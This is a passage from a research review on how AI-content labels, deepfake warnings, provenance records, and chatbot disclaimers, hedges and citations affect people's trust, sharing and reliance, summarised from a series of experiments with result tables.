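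Distrust of real pictures may be as big a problem. *AI Images, Labels and News Demand* (Adena, Alabrese and colleagues, 2025) showed 2,870 British adults a real news article about protests in California, with either the original agency photograph or a very similar image made with OpenAI's DALL·E. Half of each group also saw a line under the picture, either the photographer's credit or a notice that the image was AI-generated. Participants could ask for the news outlet's weekly newsletter, and then had to say whether the picture was AI-generated.

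| Picture | Thought it was AI-generated | Asked for the newsletter |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph, no credit | 47.2% | 36.5% |
| Photograph, with credit | 42.9% | 39.3% |
| AI image, no label | 45.8% | 37.0% |
| AI image, with label | 51.6% | 37.2% |

Without a credit or label, people were no more likely to suspect the AI image than the photograph. With them, people's ability to tell the two pictures apart, measured as d' in signal detection theory, rose from about zero to 0.22, which is still close to guessing. Almost half of those who saw the AI label said soon afterwards that the image was not AI-generated, although they had spent an average of more than a minute and a half on the page.

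The picture's true origin and the label made no clear difference to how many people wanted the newsletter. But people who thought the picture was AI-generated were about ten percentage points less likely to ask for the newsletter than those who thought it was real, and they rated the outlet's quality lower. This was true even when the picture was a real photograph.

Adena and colleagues conclude that people's beliefs about the picture drove their behaviour. But the researchers could randomly assign only the picture and the label, not those beliefs. Someone who already distrusted the news might have been more likely to suspect AI and less likely to want a newsletter. The question about AI also came after the newsletter decision, so some people might have cited AI to justify a decision they had made for another reason.

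The researchers tried to avoid this problem by analysing only the differences in belief that the labels had created. In this analysis, believing that the picture was AI-generated still lowered ratings of the outlet, but the estimate for newsletter demand was too imprecise to be useful. This method is valid only if a label affects opinions of the outlet solely by changing beliefs about the picture, which may not be the case. One participant took the line under the image to mean that AI had written the whole article, much as readers of labelled headlines tend to assume full automation.

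### Confessions that viewers knew were fake

An AI-generated picture or video may still affect what a viewer thinks even if she notices, understands and believes its label. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested this in three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 participants, reported in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*.

In the first two, Americans watched what looked like secret footage of John Carter, a fictional local official, admitting in a bar that he had taken a bribe (Clark and Lewandowsky, *Seeing is Believing*). Some participants saw a deepfake in which software had swapped one actor's face for another's, and some saw the original recording. A control group saw a version in which slot machine noise drowned out the incriminating words. This group's answers provide the missing benchmark by showing what people thought without hearing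 the confession.

Before watching the video, some participants read a specific warning that it "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". In the second experiment, others read only a general warning that deepfakes exist. Everyone then rated whether Carter was guilty, from −3 (definitely not) through 0 (impossible to say) to +3 (definitely yes).

| Warning | Real video | Deepfake |
|---|---|---|
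| None | 2.18 | 2.14 |
| General | 1.49 | 0.73 |
| Specific | 1.29 | 0.62 |

*Average guilt ratings in the second experiment. The control group's average was −0.29.*

Without a warning, the deepfake confession raised the guilt rating 2.43 points above the control group's. With the specific warning, the increase was 0.91 points, so the warning removed a little under two-thirds of the deepfake's influence. In the first experiment, people who received the specific warning gave an average guilt rating of 0.87, compared with −0.40 in the control group.

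Disbelief in the warning can't explain all of the video's remaining influence. Of the 75 people who were warned in the first experiment, 52 said that the video was a deepfake. The average guilt rating among those 52 was also 0.87, and more than half of them concluded that Carter was guilty and gave the video's content as a reason.

In the third experiment, a fictional vegan influencer, Amelia Palmer, confessed that someone had seen her eating a burger. For the deepfake, the warning reduced the share of people who judged her guilty because of the video from 87.5% to 56%, but for the real recording it reduced that share only from 83.3% to 78.9%.

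This pattern suggests that a warning can help people tell a fake video from a real one. In the second experiment, too, the ratings for the real and fake confessions were almost identical without a warning and about 0.7 points apart with one, though that difference could be due to chance. Most participants who thought that a video was fake pointed to something in the video itself, such as a visual defect. The warning may have made them look for flaws, which is the kind of careful examination that sceptics think labels rarely cause. But the deepfakes in these experiments dated from 2022 to 2024, and looking closely will help less as the software improves and leaves fewer flaws to find.

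A mistaken or dishonest warning can also protect a guilty person. When Clark and Lewandowsky told people that the real video of Carter was a deepfake, the average guilt rating dropped from 2.18 to 1.29. Legal scholars use the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage someone gains by dismissing a genuine recording as fake.

### Were people just following the story?

John Carter, the man who confesses to taking a bribe in the deepfake, is fictional, so participants couldn't be wrong about whether he took one. Some may have treated the confession as part of the plot, the way a film audience accepts that a character is a murderer. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule this out, although no participant's written explanation suggested confusion about it.

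The study's screening may also have exaggerated the effect. It excluded participants who couldn't say where Carter had hidden the money, and some of them may have stopped listening because the warning had told them the video was fake.

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two much larger experiments that repeated the basic result, each with 1,250 British participants. People read about a hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake in which a supposed witness accused a local politician. The warning also described the content as "likely to be false", which most AI labels do not. It reduced the video's influence, but people who received it still gave clearly higher guilt ratings than those who saw no video.

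Spearing and colleagues also tried discrediting the witness. A voiceover introduced her either as a respected doctor or as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. Even together, the deepfake warning and the damaging introduction removed only about half of the influence the video had with neither. The warning also made people trust the voiceover less, although it hadn't mentioned the voiceover.

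These experiments still used a fictional politician, but Michael Hameleers and colleagues found something similar in a 2021 study of deepfakes of real ones. They showed more than 3,000 Americans and Dutch people either a genuine political speech or a deepfake, according to *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026). The American deepfake made Nancy Pelosi seem to sympathise with the rioters who stormed the US Capitol. The Dutch one showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, attacking immigrants.

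Participants found the deepfakes much less believable than the genuine speeches, but watching the deepfakes still lowered their opinion of the politicians. The damage was greatest among the politicians' own supporters. A fact-check shown straight after the video made people believe it less, but didn't repair the politician's reputation. Most of the damage faded within a week regardless of the fact-check, although among Americans, seeing the video twice increased the damage.

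Nobody should think less of Pelosi because of words she never spoke, even though a lower opinion of a politician isn't a factual error the way a false belief about a bribe is.

### What a believed label leaves behind

Psychologists call this the continued influence effect, in which information keeps affecting people's judgements after they have accepted that it is false. One explanation is that a correction can leave an event unexplained. If the witness's accusation is fake, nobody knows who drove the car, and people may prefer a bad answer to no answer. Another is that a vivid scene creates an impression of a person that doesn't depend on whether the scene is real. The first explanation fits the hit-and-run better than the political deepfakes, because Pelosi's fake speech didn't explain an unsolved event.

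Because of this effect, there is a limit to what any label can achieve by changing beliefs about a picture's origin. Clearer wording or a more prominent position might persuade more people that a video is fake. But in Clark and Lewandowsky's first experiment, participants who believed the warning were no less influenced by the video than the whole group that received it. In the third experiment, those who believed the warning gave lower guilt ratings, 0.67 compared with 1.04, but still judged Palmer more likely guilty than not. People who accept a warning may differ from those who don't, so these figures can't show exactly what would happen if everyone believed it, but they suggest that some of the influence would remain.

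A label might work better if it gave people accurate information to replace the false claim. For the false ward story, the label could link to the hospital's statement that the ward is open and explain that the picture of the locked door is AI-generated. But someone would have to investigate the story first, which labels about origin are meant to avoid.

Covers have an advantage here because a video can't influence people who never watch it. Clark and Lewandowsky go further and argue that platforms should consider removing or prohibiting harmful deepfakes. Removal takes away the viewer's choice, and the experiment with the real confession shows what can happen when someone wrongly calls a genuine recording fake.

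### Showing where a file came from

Provenance displays can mark fake images and video, and they can also give people a reason to trust real ones. C2PA, the main technical standard for provenance records, uses a cryptographic signature that makes it possible to detect tampering. But someone can remove the record by taking a screenshot, and platforms that don't support the standard may strip it when a user uploads the file.

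In 2023, K. J. Kevin Feng and colleagues published an early experiment, *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*. They showed provenance information to 595 social media users in the United States and Britain. The information often made people doubt deceptive media, especially when it showed that someone had combined several images into one. But when the provenance record was incomplete or invalid, some people also disbelieved honest media because they confused the reliability of the record with that of the media.

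Later research suggests that this confusion will be hard to avoid. In Adena and colleagues' experiment, a photographer's credit, which is a very simple provenance display, lowered the share of people who mistook the photograph for an AI-generated image by only about four percentage points, a difference that chance could explain. Höltervennhoff and colleagues held discussions with 18 people from the United States and the European Union before their main experiment. Few participants thought of file data as a way to identify AI images. Many preferred it once they heard about the alternatives, but some were surprised at how easy it was to remove.

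A missing camera record is stronger evidence that a picture is fake when more real photographs have records. Suppose a feed contains 1,000 real photographs and 1,000 fakes, and no fake has a valid record. If only 10% of the real photographs still have their records, 900 real photographs and 1,000 fakes lack one. A picture without a record then has a 47% chance of being real, close to the 50% chance for any picture in the feed. If 90% of the real photographs still have their records, that chance falls to 9%.

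For now, it would be a mistake to doubt a photograph because it has no record. The people in Feng and colleagues' experiment who disbelieved honest media made a similar mistake. If records become common, doubting a photograph without one will usually be justified, but it will still be unfair to a photographer with an old camera or a witness who sends a screenshot.

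## How an AI label combines with the outlet, the topic and the reader's attention

Most of the effects described so far are averages across everyone who got a label, including people who never noticed it. A label can work as a shortcut only if a reader sees it, decides what it means, and gives it some weight alongside the outlet's name and the content. Chaiken developed her theory through experiments with human sources, such as the likeable administrator, who were much harder to overlook than a line of small print about AI.

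### Noticing the label

In *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, König, Podszun and colleagues (2026) gave 774 German adults a short text about diets, supplements or snacks. ChatGPT had written all the texts, and a nutritional scientist had checked them. For about half of the participants, a note directly below the text said that ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence, had written it. Everyone rated the text, drafted a WhatsApp message to a friend about it, and then said whether the text had mentioned who wrote it.

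Only 41.5% of the people who got the note said there had been one. Some of them couldn't name the source, so just 35% of everyone who got the note identified it as AI. The question came late in the survey, so others may have noticed the note and then forgotten it.

In *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings*, Hedrih (2026) found that the note made no statistically significant difference to how trustworthy, interesting or understandable people found the text, or to whether they intended to follow or share it. The title fairly describes the average result, but that average is weak evidence about readers who know that AI wrote a text.

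Trustworthiness averaged 5.21 out of 7 with the note and 5.38 without it. If the note affected only the 35% of readers who could identify AI, their ratings must have fallen by about half a point (0.17 ÷ 0.35). The plausible range for the average effect ran from a rise of 0.01 standard deviations to a fall of 0.28. The same division gives a range for those readers from about zero to a fall of about 0.8 standard deviations, which would be large. The experiment therefore shows that this note has little effect on the average reader, but it can't show that readers don't care about AI authorship.

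König and colleagues found that people who noticed the note were less willing to share the text than people who missed it (3.34 and 3.83 on a seven-point scale). This gap probably reflects differences between the two groups of people rather than an effect of the note. People with more education and more nutrition knowledge were more likely to identify AI, and the group that got the note was no less willing to share overall than the group that didn't (3.65 and 3.61).

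Waddell ran a better test in July 2023 by randomly varying readers' attention. He showed 820 Americans a news story about the weather or the stock market, with a byline that named either a reporter called Blake Campbell or "Automated Insights, algorithm reporter". Half of the participants first had to spend at least five seconds on instructions that named the story's author.

The byline made no difference to the story's credibility unless participants received the instructions. Those who did found the story less credible when it was attributed to an algorithm. They rated its trustworthiness 4.57 out of 7 with the algorithm's byline and 5.10 with the human reporter's, and its authenticity 4.40 and 5.19 respectively. Besides drawing attention to the byline, the instructions may have led participants to think that authorship should matter. Even so, the result suggests that some experiments find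 no effect because people miss the label.

Readers don't always take in a label, even when it is large or prominent. In *The Transparency Dilemma*, Morosoli, van der Goot and colleagues (2025) highlighted the author line on a Dutch news headline, but fewer than half of the people who saw AI named there could later say that a human hadn't written the article. The Florida State University researchers who compared the labels "generated", "assisted" and "influenced" had more success by putting the label next to the headline and explaining it in a footnote.

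| Experiment | Where the label appeared | People who answered correctly about it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| König and colleagues | A note below the text | 35% |
| Morosoli and colleagues | A highlighted author line | About 44% |
| Waddell, no instructions | The byline | At most 53% |
| Waddell, with instructions | The byline and a notice beforehand | 98% |
| Florida State University | Beside the headline, with a footnote | 89% |

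*The first four rows cover people who saw AI named as the author. The last covers all three label wordings, and participants chose from those three, so some could have guessed correctly.*

Inattention can't explain every null result. In the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, almost everyone who saw the AI label believed it, yet the label didn't make the messages measurably less persuasive.

Labels also tend to disappear when people pass information on. Of the 569 Germans who wrote a WhatsApp message, only 17 (3%) mentioned AI. But about half of the writers had never seen the note and most of the others couldn't recall it, so perhaps 100 knew that AI had written the text. On that estimate, about one in six of those who knew passed the fact on, some of them to express doubt about the information. If the woman in the opening example hears about the maternity ward from a friend, she probably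 won't hear that the story had an AI tag.

### Guessing without a label

Readers who miss a label, or see a post without one, may still guess whether a person or an AI wrote it. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch, Jeffrey Hancock and Mor Naaman published six experiments in which 4,600 people tried to spot AI-written personal profiles from dating, professional and holiday-rental sites. The participants did little better than chance, even though the language models were much weaker than today's.

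The participants relied on bad rules. They tended to think that a person had written a profile if it included "I", contractions such as "don't", or details about family life. Language models learn from human writing and can easily produce all of these. The researchers showed that an AI could exploit the rules to write profiles that seemed more human than the ones people had written.

An accurate label spares readers this guesswork, but how they interpret it depends on whether they think the surrounding content is by AI, humans or both. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues, 2026) summarises an earlier experiment by Jakesch and others, in which people read Airbnb host profiles written by humans. Telling participants that AI had written a profile lowered their trust in the host only if they believed they were seeing a mixture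 of AI and human profiles. Jakesch's team called this the Replicant Effect.

One explanation is that people can compare hosts when only some of them use AI. A reader may then wonder why a particular host didn't make the effort to write a few sentences. AI use wouldn't set that host apart if every host did the same. Most social media feeds mix AI and human content, so experiments in which every post carries the same label may underestimate how suspicious people become. This would fit the larger penalty that Longoni's group found when people saw both AI and human labels.

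Gong, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The paradox of AI content labeling*, tested clear labels, ambiguous labels and no labels in two experiments with 760 people, using simulated posts from the video platforms Bilibili and TikTok. People were most inclined to avoid the content when the label was ambiguous, such as one saying that a video is suspected to be AI-generated. The researchers attribute this to the discomfort of seeing something that looks real alongside a hint that it may not be.

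Careful readers should react less to China's "suspected" AI label than to its definite one, but viewers were more likely to avoid videos labeled "suspected". Skipping a doubtful video may be a sensible use of time, but the viewer doesn't learn whether it is accurate.

### What brain and eye recordings add

Mitrevska and colleagues tried to find out whether a label changes how people see a picture or only what they say about it. Ratings can't separate the two, so the researchers recorded the brain activity and eye movements of 30 people looking at 240 faces, half of them real and half AI-generated. Each face appeared for four seconds with the label "Made with AI", "Made by a human" or no label, and some of the labels were wrong.

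The researchers measured brain activity with electroencephalography (EEG), which picks up small voltage changes through electrodes on the scalp. They focused on three responses. The N2 occurs about 200–350 milliseconds after a picture appears and tends to be stronger when something is unexpected. The P3 overlaps with the N2 and tends to be stronger when people revise their view of what they are seeing. The late positive potential (LPP), at about 400–800 milliseconds, tends to be stronger when a picture matters more to the viewer.

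The researchers conclude that labels draw early attention and that wrong labels make people re-evaluate a face, but the data are less certain. Correct labels increased the N2 by an estimated 0.19 microvolts, with a plausible range from −0.03 to 0.40. Wrong labels increased the P3 by an estimated 0.17 microvolts, with a range from −0.02 to 0.36. Both ranges include zero, although each effect had an estimated chance of about 96% of being positive. The LPP didn't clearly differ with the label or with whether the face was real.

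Timing is another reason for caution. Viewers had to move their eyes to the bottom corner of the picture to read the label, which normally takes about a fifth of a second before reading begins. An N2 effect is therefore more likely to be a response to the extra white box than to the words in it. The researchers had also chosen AI faces that people reliably recognised as artificial. A label saying "Made by a human" may have clashed with what viewers could already see, and the same label might not provoke that reaction on a convincing fake.

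People looked at labelled faces in more and shorter glances, but for no longer in total, so the label seems to have divided their attention. These measurements don't show whether anyone judged the faces more accurately.

### Does a trusted outlet offset the label?

The Florida State experiment varied the outlet as well as the label. In October 2025, participants read a short fashion story that appeared to come from either the news agency Reuters or the blog of a company called Big Valley Marketing. The researchers analysed the answers of 415 people who correctly recalled both the label and the type of outlet.

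| Label | Credibility of the article, out of 7 |
|---|---|
| "AI-influenced" | 5.03 |
| "AI-assisted" | 4.41 |
| "AI-generated" | 3.85 |

The label had no clear effect on the credibility of the source, which averaged 5.21 for Reuters and 4.61 for the blog. The article's credibility depended on the label but not, on average, on the outlet. So people could find Reuters credible and still doubt a story it labelled as AI-generated. The labels' effect on the article's credibility differed slightly between the outlets, and the Reuters name may have weakened the effect of the word "generated" a little.

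This experiment was a weak test of trust in an outlet. Before reading the story, participants rated their attitude to Reuters at 62 out of 100 and to the blog at 64, so they didn't favour Reuters to begin with. Every version of the story also carried some AI label, so the experiment could compare wordings but couldn't measure the effect of having a label at all.

Wang and colleagues' British experiment does include that comparison. Their article looked like a BBC News page, and the ChatGPT label still lowered its rated accuracy. A well-known name therefore doesn't eliminate the drop, though it may reduce it. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to publish the same article with and without a label under both a trusted name and a distrusted one.

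Even if an outlet's good reputation did protect an article, that would help readers only if the outlet deserved its reputation. A forged BBC page carrying the maternity ward story would get the same protection.

### Does the topic matter?

Morosoli and colleagues gave each of 207 Dutch adults one of two headlines, about a donation to the national museum or about rising immigration, on a page that named no outlet. Naming AI rather than a human journalist as the author lowered the source's credibility by roughly 0.4 standard deviations, and the researchers found no difference in this effect between the topics. In surveys, however, people say they mind AI more in political news than in sport.

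Sharing followed a different pattern. The AI label made people less willing to share the immigration story but not the museum story. The researchers suggest that people worry more about their reputation when they share political news. However, the result was close to the usual threshold for significance and needs repeating. Each version had only about 50 readers, and the researchers had removed more than a quarter of the original 286 participants, partly for unusual answers.

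Waddell varied how political a story was while keeping its subject the same. Some participants read a story that reported only temperatures or share prices. Others read a version that also said the temperatures were evidence of climate change, or that President Biden's policies had caused the stock market to rise. Neither the added claims nor participants' own views on those issues changed the effect of the algorithm's byline.

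The effect of an AI label may depend more on what people want from the content than on its subject. Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *See, trust, and interact*, studied 60 students at a high school in Henan, China. When a label identified the author of a friendly comment as an AI bot, the students trusted the bot more and were more willing to talk to it. When a label identified a news picture as AI-generated, they trusted the post less. A friendly comment can be supportive whoever wrote it, but a news picture is supposed to show what happened. These results are tentative because each group had only about 20 students.

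### Do careful readers rely on the label less?

According to the heuristic-systematic model, people who care about a subject and know something about it should rely less on a label when the content gives them clear evidence. The experiments offer little support for this, but few of them tested it properly.

Lin and Zhang found that readers' involvement made only a limited difference to how they responded to labels. Waddell's participants with strong opinions on climate change or Biden's policies responded much like the others. But people can have strong opinions on a topic without having a reason to think carefully. Chaiken gave some students such a reason by telling them they would have to discuss the topic later, but none of these labelling experiments included anything similar.

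A label may influence knowledgeable people more because they are more likely to notice it. In the German experiment, each extra year of education raised the odds of identifying AI by about 14%, and each extra correct answer on a nutrition quiz raised them by about 15%. Toff and Simon's label likewise reduced trust most among people who knew the most about journalism. In the Florida State experiment, people who considered themselves good at using AI responded to the labels much like everyone else when they judged the source.

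This doesn't contradict the model, since careful readers can reasonably take the source into account. The Florida State footnotes explained how much control a human had kept under each label. Someone who rated the "generated" article lower might have been following a crude rule about AI, or might have read the footnote and concluded that an editor had done less work on it. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell from the ratings which explanation is right.

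Waddell measured belief in the machine heuristic directly by asking people whether they agreed that a news story must be objective and free of bias if an algorithm wrote it. Agreement averaged only 2.89 out of 7. The byline didn't clearly change agreement, and agreement didn't explain why the algorithm's stories seemed less credible, so the heuristic, at least in this form, wasn't responsible. The lower ratings therefore have no tested explanation. People may have thought of AI's mistakes, or felt that a story without a human author lacked something.

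An even bigger gap is that none of these researchers rushed some participants and gave others more time, which would be the simplest way to test whether the label loses influence as people think more. They also didn't test labels with both strong and weak arguments, which Maheswaran and Chaiken used in their answering machine study. Without such evidence, the idea that people use the label as a shortcut remains a plausible description of the results rather than a finding.

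### Does a label make anyone check?

An AI-origin label could help readers tell a true text from a false one mainly by prompting them to check it, but what people say they would do may differ from what they do. Wittenberg and colleagues asked people how likely they were to look for more information, which measures intention. Wang and colleagues found that their label slightly reduced people's stated interest in learning more about basic income, the opposite of the effect a label would need to encourage checking.

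Chen and colleagues came closer to measuring behaviour by tracking where the students looked. One group saw news posts with the plain label "Image is AI-generated". Another saw a longer label that described how the AI had learned and asked them to "carefully discern". Students looked at the posts for an average of 2.52 seconds without a label, 2.81 seconds with the plain label and 2.26 seconds with the longer one. They spent the least time on posts with the label that asked for care, perhaps because it was wordier and more technical.

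The extra 0.3 seconds that students spent looking at the text beside a labelled image is weaker evidence of fact-checking awareness than the researchers suggest. It is enough time to read a word or two, and a student could have spent it wondering how the AI had drawn the flames in a picture of a wildfire. Students also can't verify a claim, such as that a council has closed a maternity ward, just by looking at a post for longer.

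Kaiser and colleagues measured checking by counting visits to a second website, and their full-page warnings increased those visits dramatically. But the warnings blocked the page and described it as harmful or false, so the result doesn't show that a small AI label would have the same effect. The German, Dutch, Chinese and American experiments on AI labels described above didn't record whether anyone opened another page or ran a search, so it's still unclear whether such labels prompt people to check.

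Even a label that prompts some readers to check posts might barely change how well readers, on average, tell true posts from false ones. Suppose that without a label, readers accept 70% of true posts and 30% of false ones, and that a label leads an extra 5% of readers to check and reach the right answer every time. Acceptance would rise to 71.5% for true posts and fall to 28.5% for false ones, widening the gap from 40 percentage points to 43. If each participant judged four true and four false posts, researchers would need roughly 3,700 people to detect that change reliably.

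## Disclaimers and citations on chatbot answers

Experiments on AI labels rarely record whether people check a post. Studies of chatbots often record whether users check an answer, because that is the main decision users face. They already know that AI wrote the answer, so a label saying so would add nothing, but they still need to know whether they can act on it.

Suppose the woman in the opening example asks a chatbot about the library and the maternity ward. It answers correctly that the library will open on Sundays from January, but wrongly that the ward has closed. A notice helps her only if it leads her to accept the first answer and reject the second. A general disclaimer such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" appears under both answers, so it can help only indirectly, by prompting her to read them more critically or check the council's website.

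### A disclaimer and two alternatives

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested whether a constant disclaimer has this indirect effect. They asked 400 Americans to answer two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the law school admission test, and to estimate the number of chickpeas in one photographed jar and jellybeans in another. Participants answered each problem alone, read advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and then answered again, with a small bonus for accuracy both times. The researchers randomly chose whether each piece of advice was good or bad.

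One group saw the advice unchanged. A second group saw the same reminder at the end of every piece of advice, telling them to verify it because the chatbot might not have the user's full context. A third group saw red and pink highlighting on the words the model had generated with the least confidence. The last group saw advice that gave reasons for an answer without stating it and, for the jars, left out the final step of the calculation.

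| Version of the advice | Logic: followed good advice | Logic: followed bad advice | Jars: followed good advice | Jars: followed bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 80% | 61% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 74% | 53% |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 80% | 58% |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 37% | 45% | 45% |

*Cases in which the advice differed from the participant's first answer, calculated from Bo and colleagues' figures. For the jars, following the advice means moving more than halfway towards it.*

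On the logic questions, people followed bad advice less often with highlighting or implicit answers, but they also tended to follow good advice less often. Bo and colleagues measured appropriate reliance by dividing how often people followed good advice by how often they followed bad advice. This ratio was 1.17 for plain advice and rose significantly to 1.62 with the disclaimer. The increases to 1.35 with highlighting and 1.54 with implicit answers were not statistically significant. On the jars, nothing improved the ratio, and people who had to finish the calculation themselves followed good and bad advice equally often.

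Surprisingly, the disclaimer helped people distinguish good answers from bad ones, even though the same sentence appeared under every answer. Their sensitivity to the difference (d') rose from about 0.3 to 0.7. One explanation is that participants had just worked through the question themselves and could see the whole argument, so they were able to act on a reminder to verify. The disclaimer may help less when someone asks a simple factual question, such as when a library opens, because the answer contains no argument to check.

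The improvement could also be luck. The researchers tested three interventions on two kinds of problem, and if none of them worked, there would still be about a one-in-four chance of at least one significant result. Final accuracy on the logic questions didn't clearly differ between the groups. Across all groups, accuracy rose from 36.0% before the advice to 46.1% after. It would have reached 62.1% if people had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the AI's.

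Each participant also saw the disclaimer only four times. Bo and colleagues warn of alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore a warning that is usually unfounded. A daily user of ChatGPT has seen its permanent disclaimer thousands of times, and the disclaimer appears near the text box instead of at the end of the answer.

Participants rated their confidence before and after the advice. On the logic questions, their confidence rose more when they had wrongly followed or wrongly rejected the advice than when they had made the right choice, though this difference was clear only in the highlighting group. The disclaimer did better here too. Among people who followed the advice, only those who saw the disclaimer had a clearly smaller rise in confidence after bad advice than after good advice.

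Later evidence on general warnings is less encouraging. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on how people respond to AI answers that are plausible but wrong. In one trial it describes, a standard "ChatGPT can make mistakes" warning had no effect on whether medical students took ChatGPT's diagnostic advice. In another study, notices about sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of particular false claims. The review concludes that general warnings are among the easiest measures to introduce but have the weakest and most mixed effects.

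### Making people answer first

Everyone in Bo and colleagues' experiment had to answer before seeing the AI's answer. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which means designing software so that people have to think before they can rely on it. Other forms make users wait for the AI's advice or ask for it.

In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested several ways of presenting AI suggestions to people making decisions about nutrition. These designs made people rely less on wrong suggestions than simply showing the suggestions with explanations did. But people gave their worst ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy thinking hard.

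In Bo and colleagues' experiment, people who had to work out the AI's estimate for the jars spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to their time on the original problem, as people who saw plain advice. The extra time didn't make them better at choosing between good and bad advice. Bo and colleagues suspect that many people skipped the calculation because it seemed not worth the effort.

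How much a first answer helps also depends on how good the user is compared with the AI. Suppose the user gets 36% of five-option questions right, as the participants did, and the AI gets 90% right. If their mistakes are unrelated and fall evenly across the wrong options, an answer they agree on has about a 95% chance of being right. When they disagree, the AI still has about an 87% chance of being right, so the user should normally take its answer. If the AI is right only half the time, those chances fall to 69% when they agree and 43% when they disagree, so disagreement is a much stronger reason to check.

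Committing to an answer first is therefore a better safeguard against a weak AI than against a strong one, though it takes the same effort with either. It may still be worthwhile in a classroom, where students are supposed to learn from the attempt.

### "I'm not sure, but..."

A chatbot can also express doubt about a particular answer. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024) tested this with 404 Americans, who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any resources they liked. Most saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on the other four.

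For one group, half of the AI's answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For another, half began with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's unclear, but it seems". The researchers chose which answers to hedge at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other.

| What participants saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
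|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% | 63.9% |
| AI answers, half with impersonal hedges | 88.7% | 40.1% | 67.9% |
| AI answers, half with first-person hedges | 90.2% | 47.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI answers | 77.9% | 64.7% | 74.2% |

*Estimates from separate statistical models, so the overall figures are not simple averages of the other two.*

First-person hedges clearly raised overall accuracy, while the gain from impersonal hedges could be due to chance. The improvement came from questions the AI got wrong.

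The hedges were placed at random, so they can't have helped people by pointing to the errors. People who saw first-person hedges were less likely to agree with a hedged answer whether it was right or wrong. But when the AI's answer was wrong and carried no hedge, their accuracy was still higher than that of the group without hedges (43.6% compared with 33.0%). Seeing hedges on some answers may have made them more careful with all of them.

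People in the first-person group also reported doing their own internet search more often when the answer was hedged, for 34.1% of those questions compared with 23.0% of the others. This is better evidence that a notice prompts checking than any of the AI-label experiments provide, although the searches were self-reported.

People who saw no AI answers did best overall. They drew on their own internet searches for 93% of their answers, compared with 19% for people who saw AI answers without hedges. But the AI was wrong half the time, much more often than a good chatbot would be on most questions. If people behaved the same way with a better AI, seeing its answers would help them once it was right more than about 75% of the time, or about 58% with first-person hedges. If the AI was right 90% of the time, users would be right about 83% of the time without hedges and 86% with first-person hedges,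 compared with 77% without AI.

People who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use the system again, which gives companies a commercial reason to avoid hedging. Microsoft includes this kind of wording in its advice to designers, but warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire and need testing with a product's actual users.

Small changes in wording can greatly change how much people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on answers beginning "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". This sensitivity to wording is useful if the wording matches the chance of error, but dangerous if a model sounds certain when it is wrong.

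### Fixed and varying warnings

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 10 wrong. Checking an answer takes one minute and catches any mistake, while acting on a wrong answer wastes five minutes. A fixed warning that 10% of answers are wrong gives the user no reason to check any of them, because each check would save only half a minute on average (10% of five minutes).

Now suppose the software marks 20 answers as doubtful, and eight of those are wrong. Checking a marked answer saves her two minutes on average (40% of five), so it is worth the effort. She can reasonably accept the 80 unmarked answers without checking them, since only two are wrong.

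| Warning and response | Errors caught | Minutes spent checking | Minutes lost to errors | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed warning, she checks nothing | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Fixed warning, she checks everything | 10 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Varying warning, she checks marked answers | 8 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Randomly placed marks, she checks marked answers | 2 | 20 | 40 | 60 |

The varying warning is the best of these, but random marks are worse than no checking at all. With a fixed warning, she should check every answer if a mistake would waste more than ten minutes. With the varying warning, she should check the unmarked answers only if a mistake would waste more than 40 minutes. A pregnant woman asking about a maternity ward should probably check with either warning.

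A warning that varies with the answer therefore depends on software that can detect when an answer is likely to be wrong. The highlighting in Bo and colleagues' experiment was a crude attempt at this, because it showed the model's uncertainty about each word. That uncertainty can be high in a true sentence, where either "large" or "big" would fit, and low throughout a false one. Blanchard and colleagues describe a more promising approach, in which researchers adjusted a model's explanations to match its internal confidence. This narrowed the gap between users' confidence and the model's accuracy.

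Users also have to interpret the warning correctly. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed AI-generated search answers to a representative sample of 4,927 American adults. Some versions used orange to mark passages where the model had low confidence, and others also used green where it had high confidence. Both lowered trust and willingness to share, though the version with green did so less. Participants seem to have taken the colours partly as a general sign that something might be wrong.

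### Explanations and sources

Chatbots usually give reasons for an answer, and many also list sources. Both could help a user judge the answer, or simply make it more convincing. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which 308 American participants answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional chatbot that was right half the time. Its answers came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither.

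| What came with the answer | Agreed when the chatbot was right | Agreed when the chatbot was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation only | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources only | 73.4% | 68.2% |
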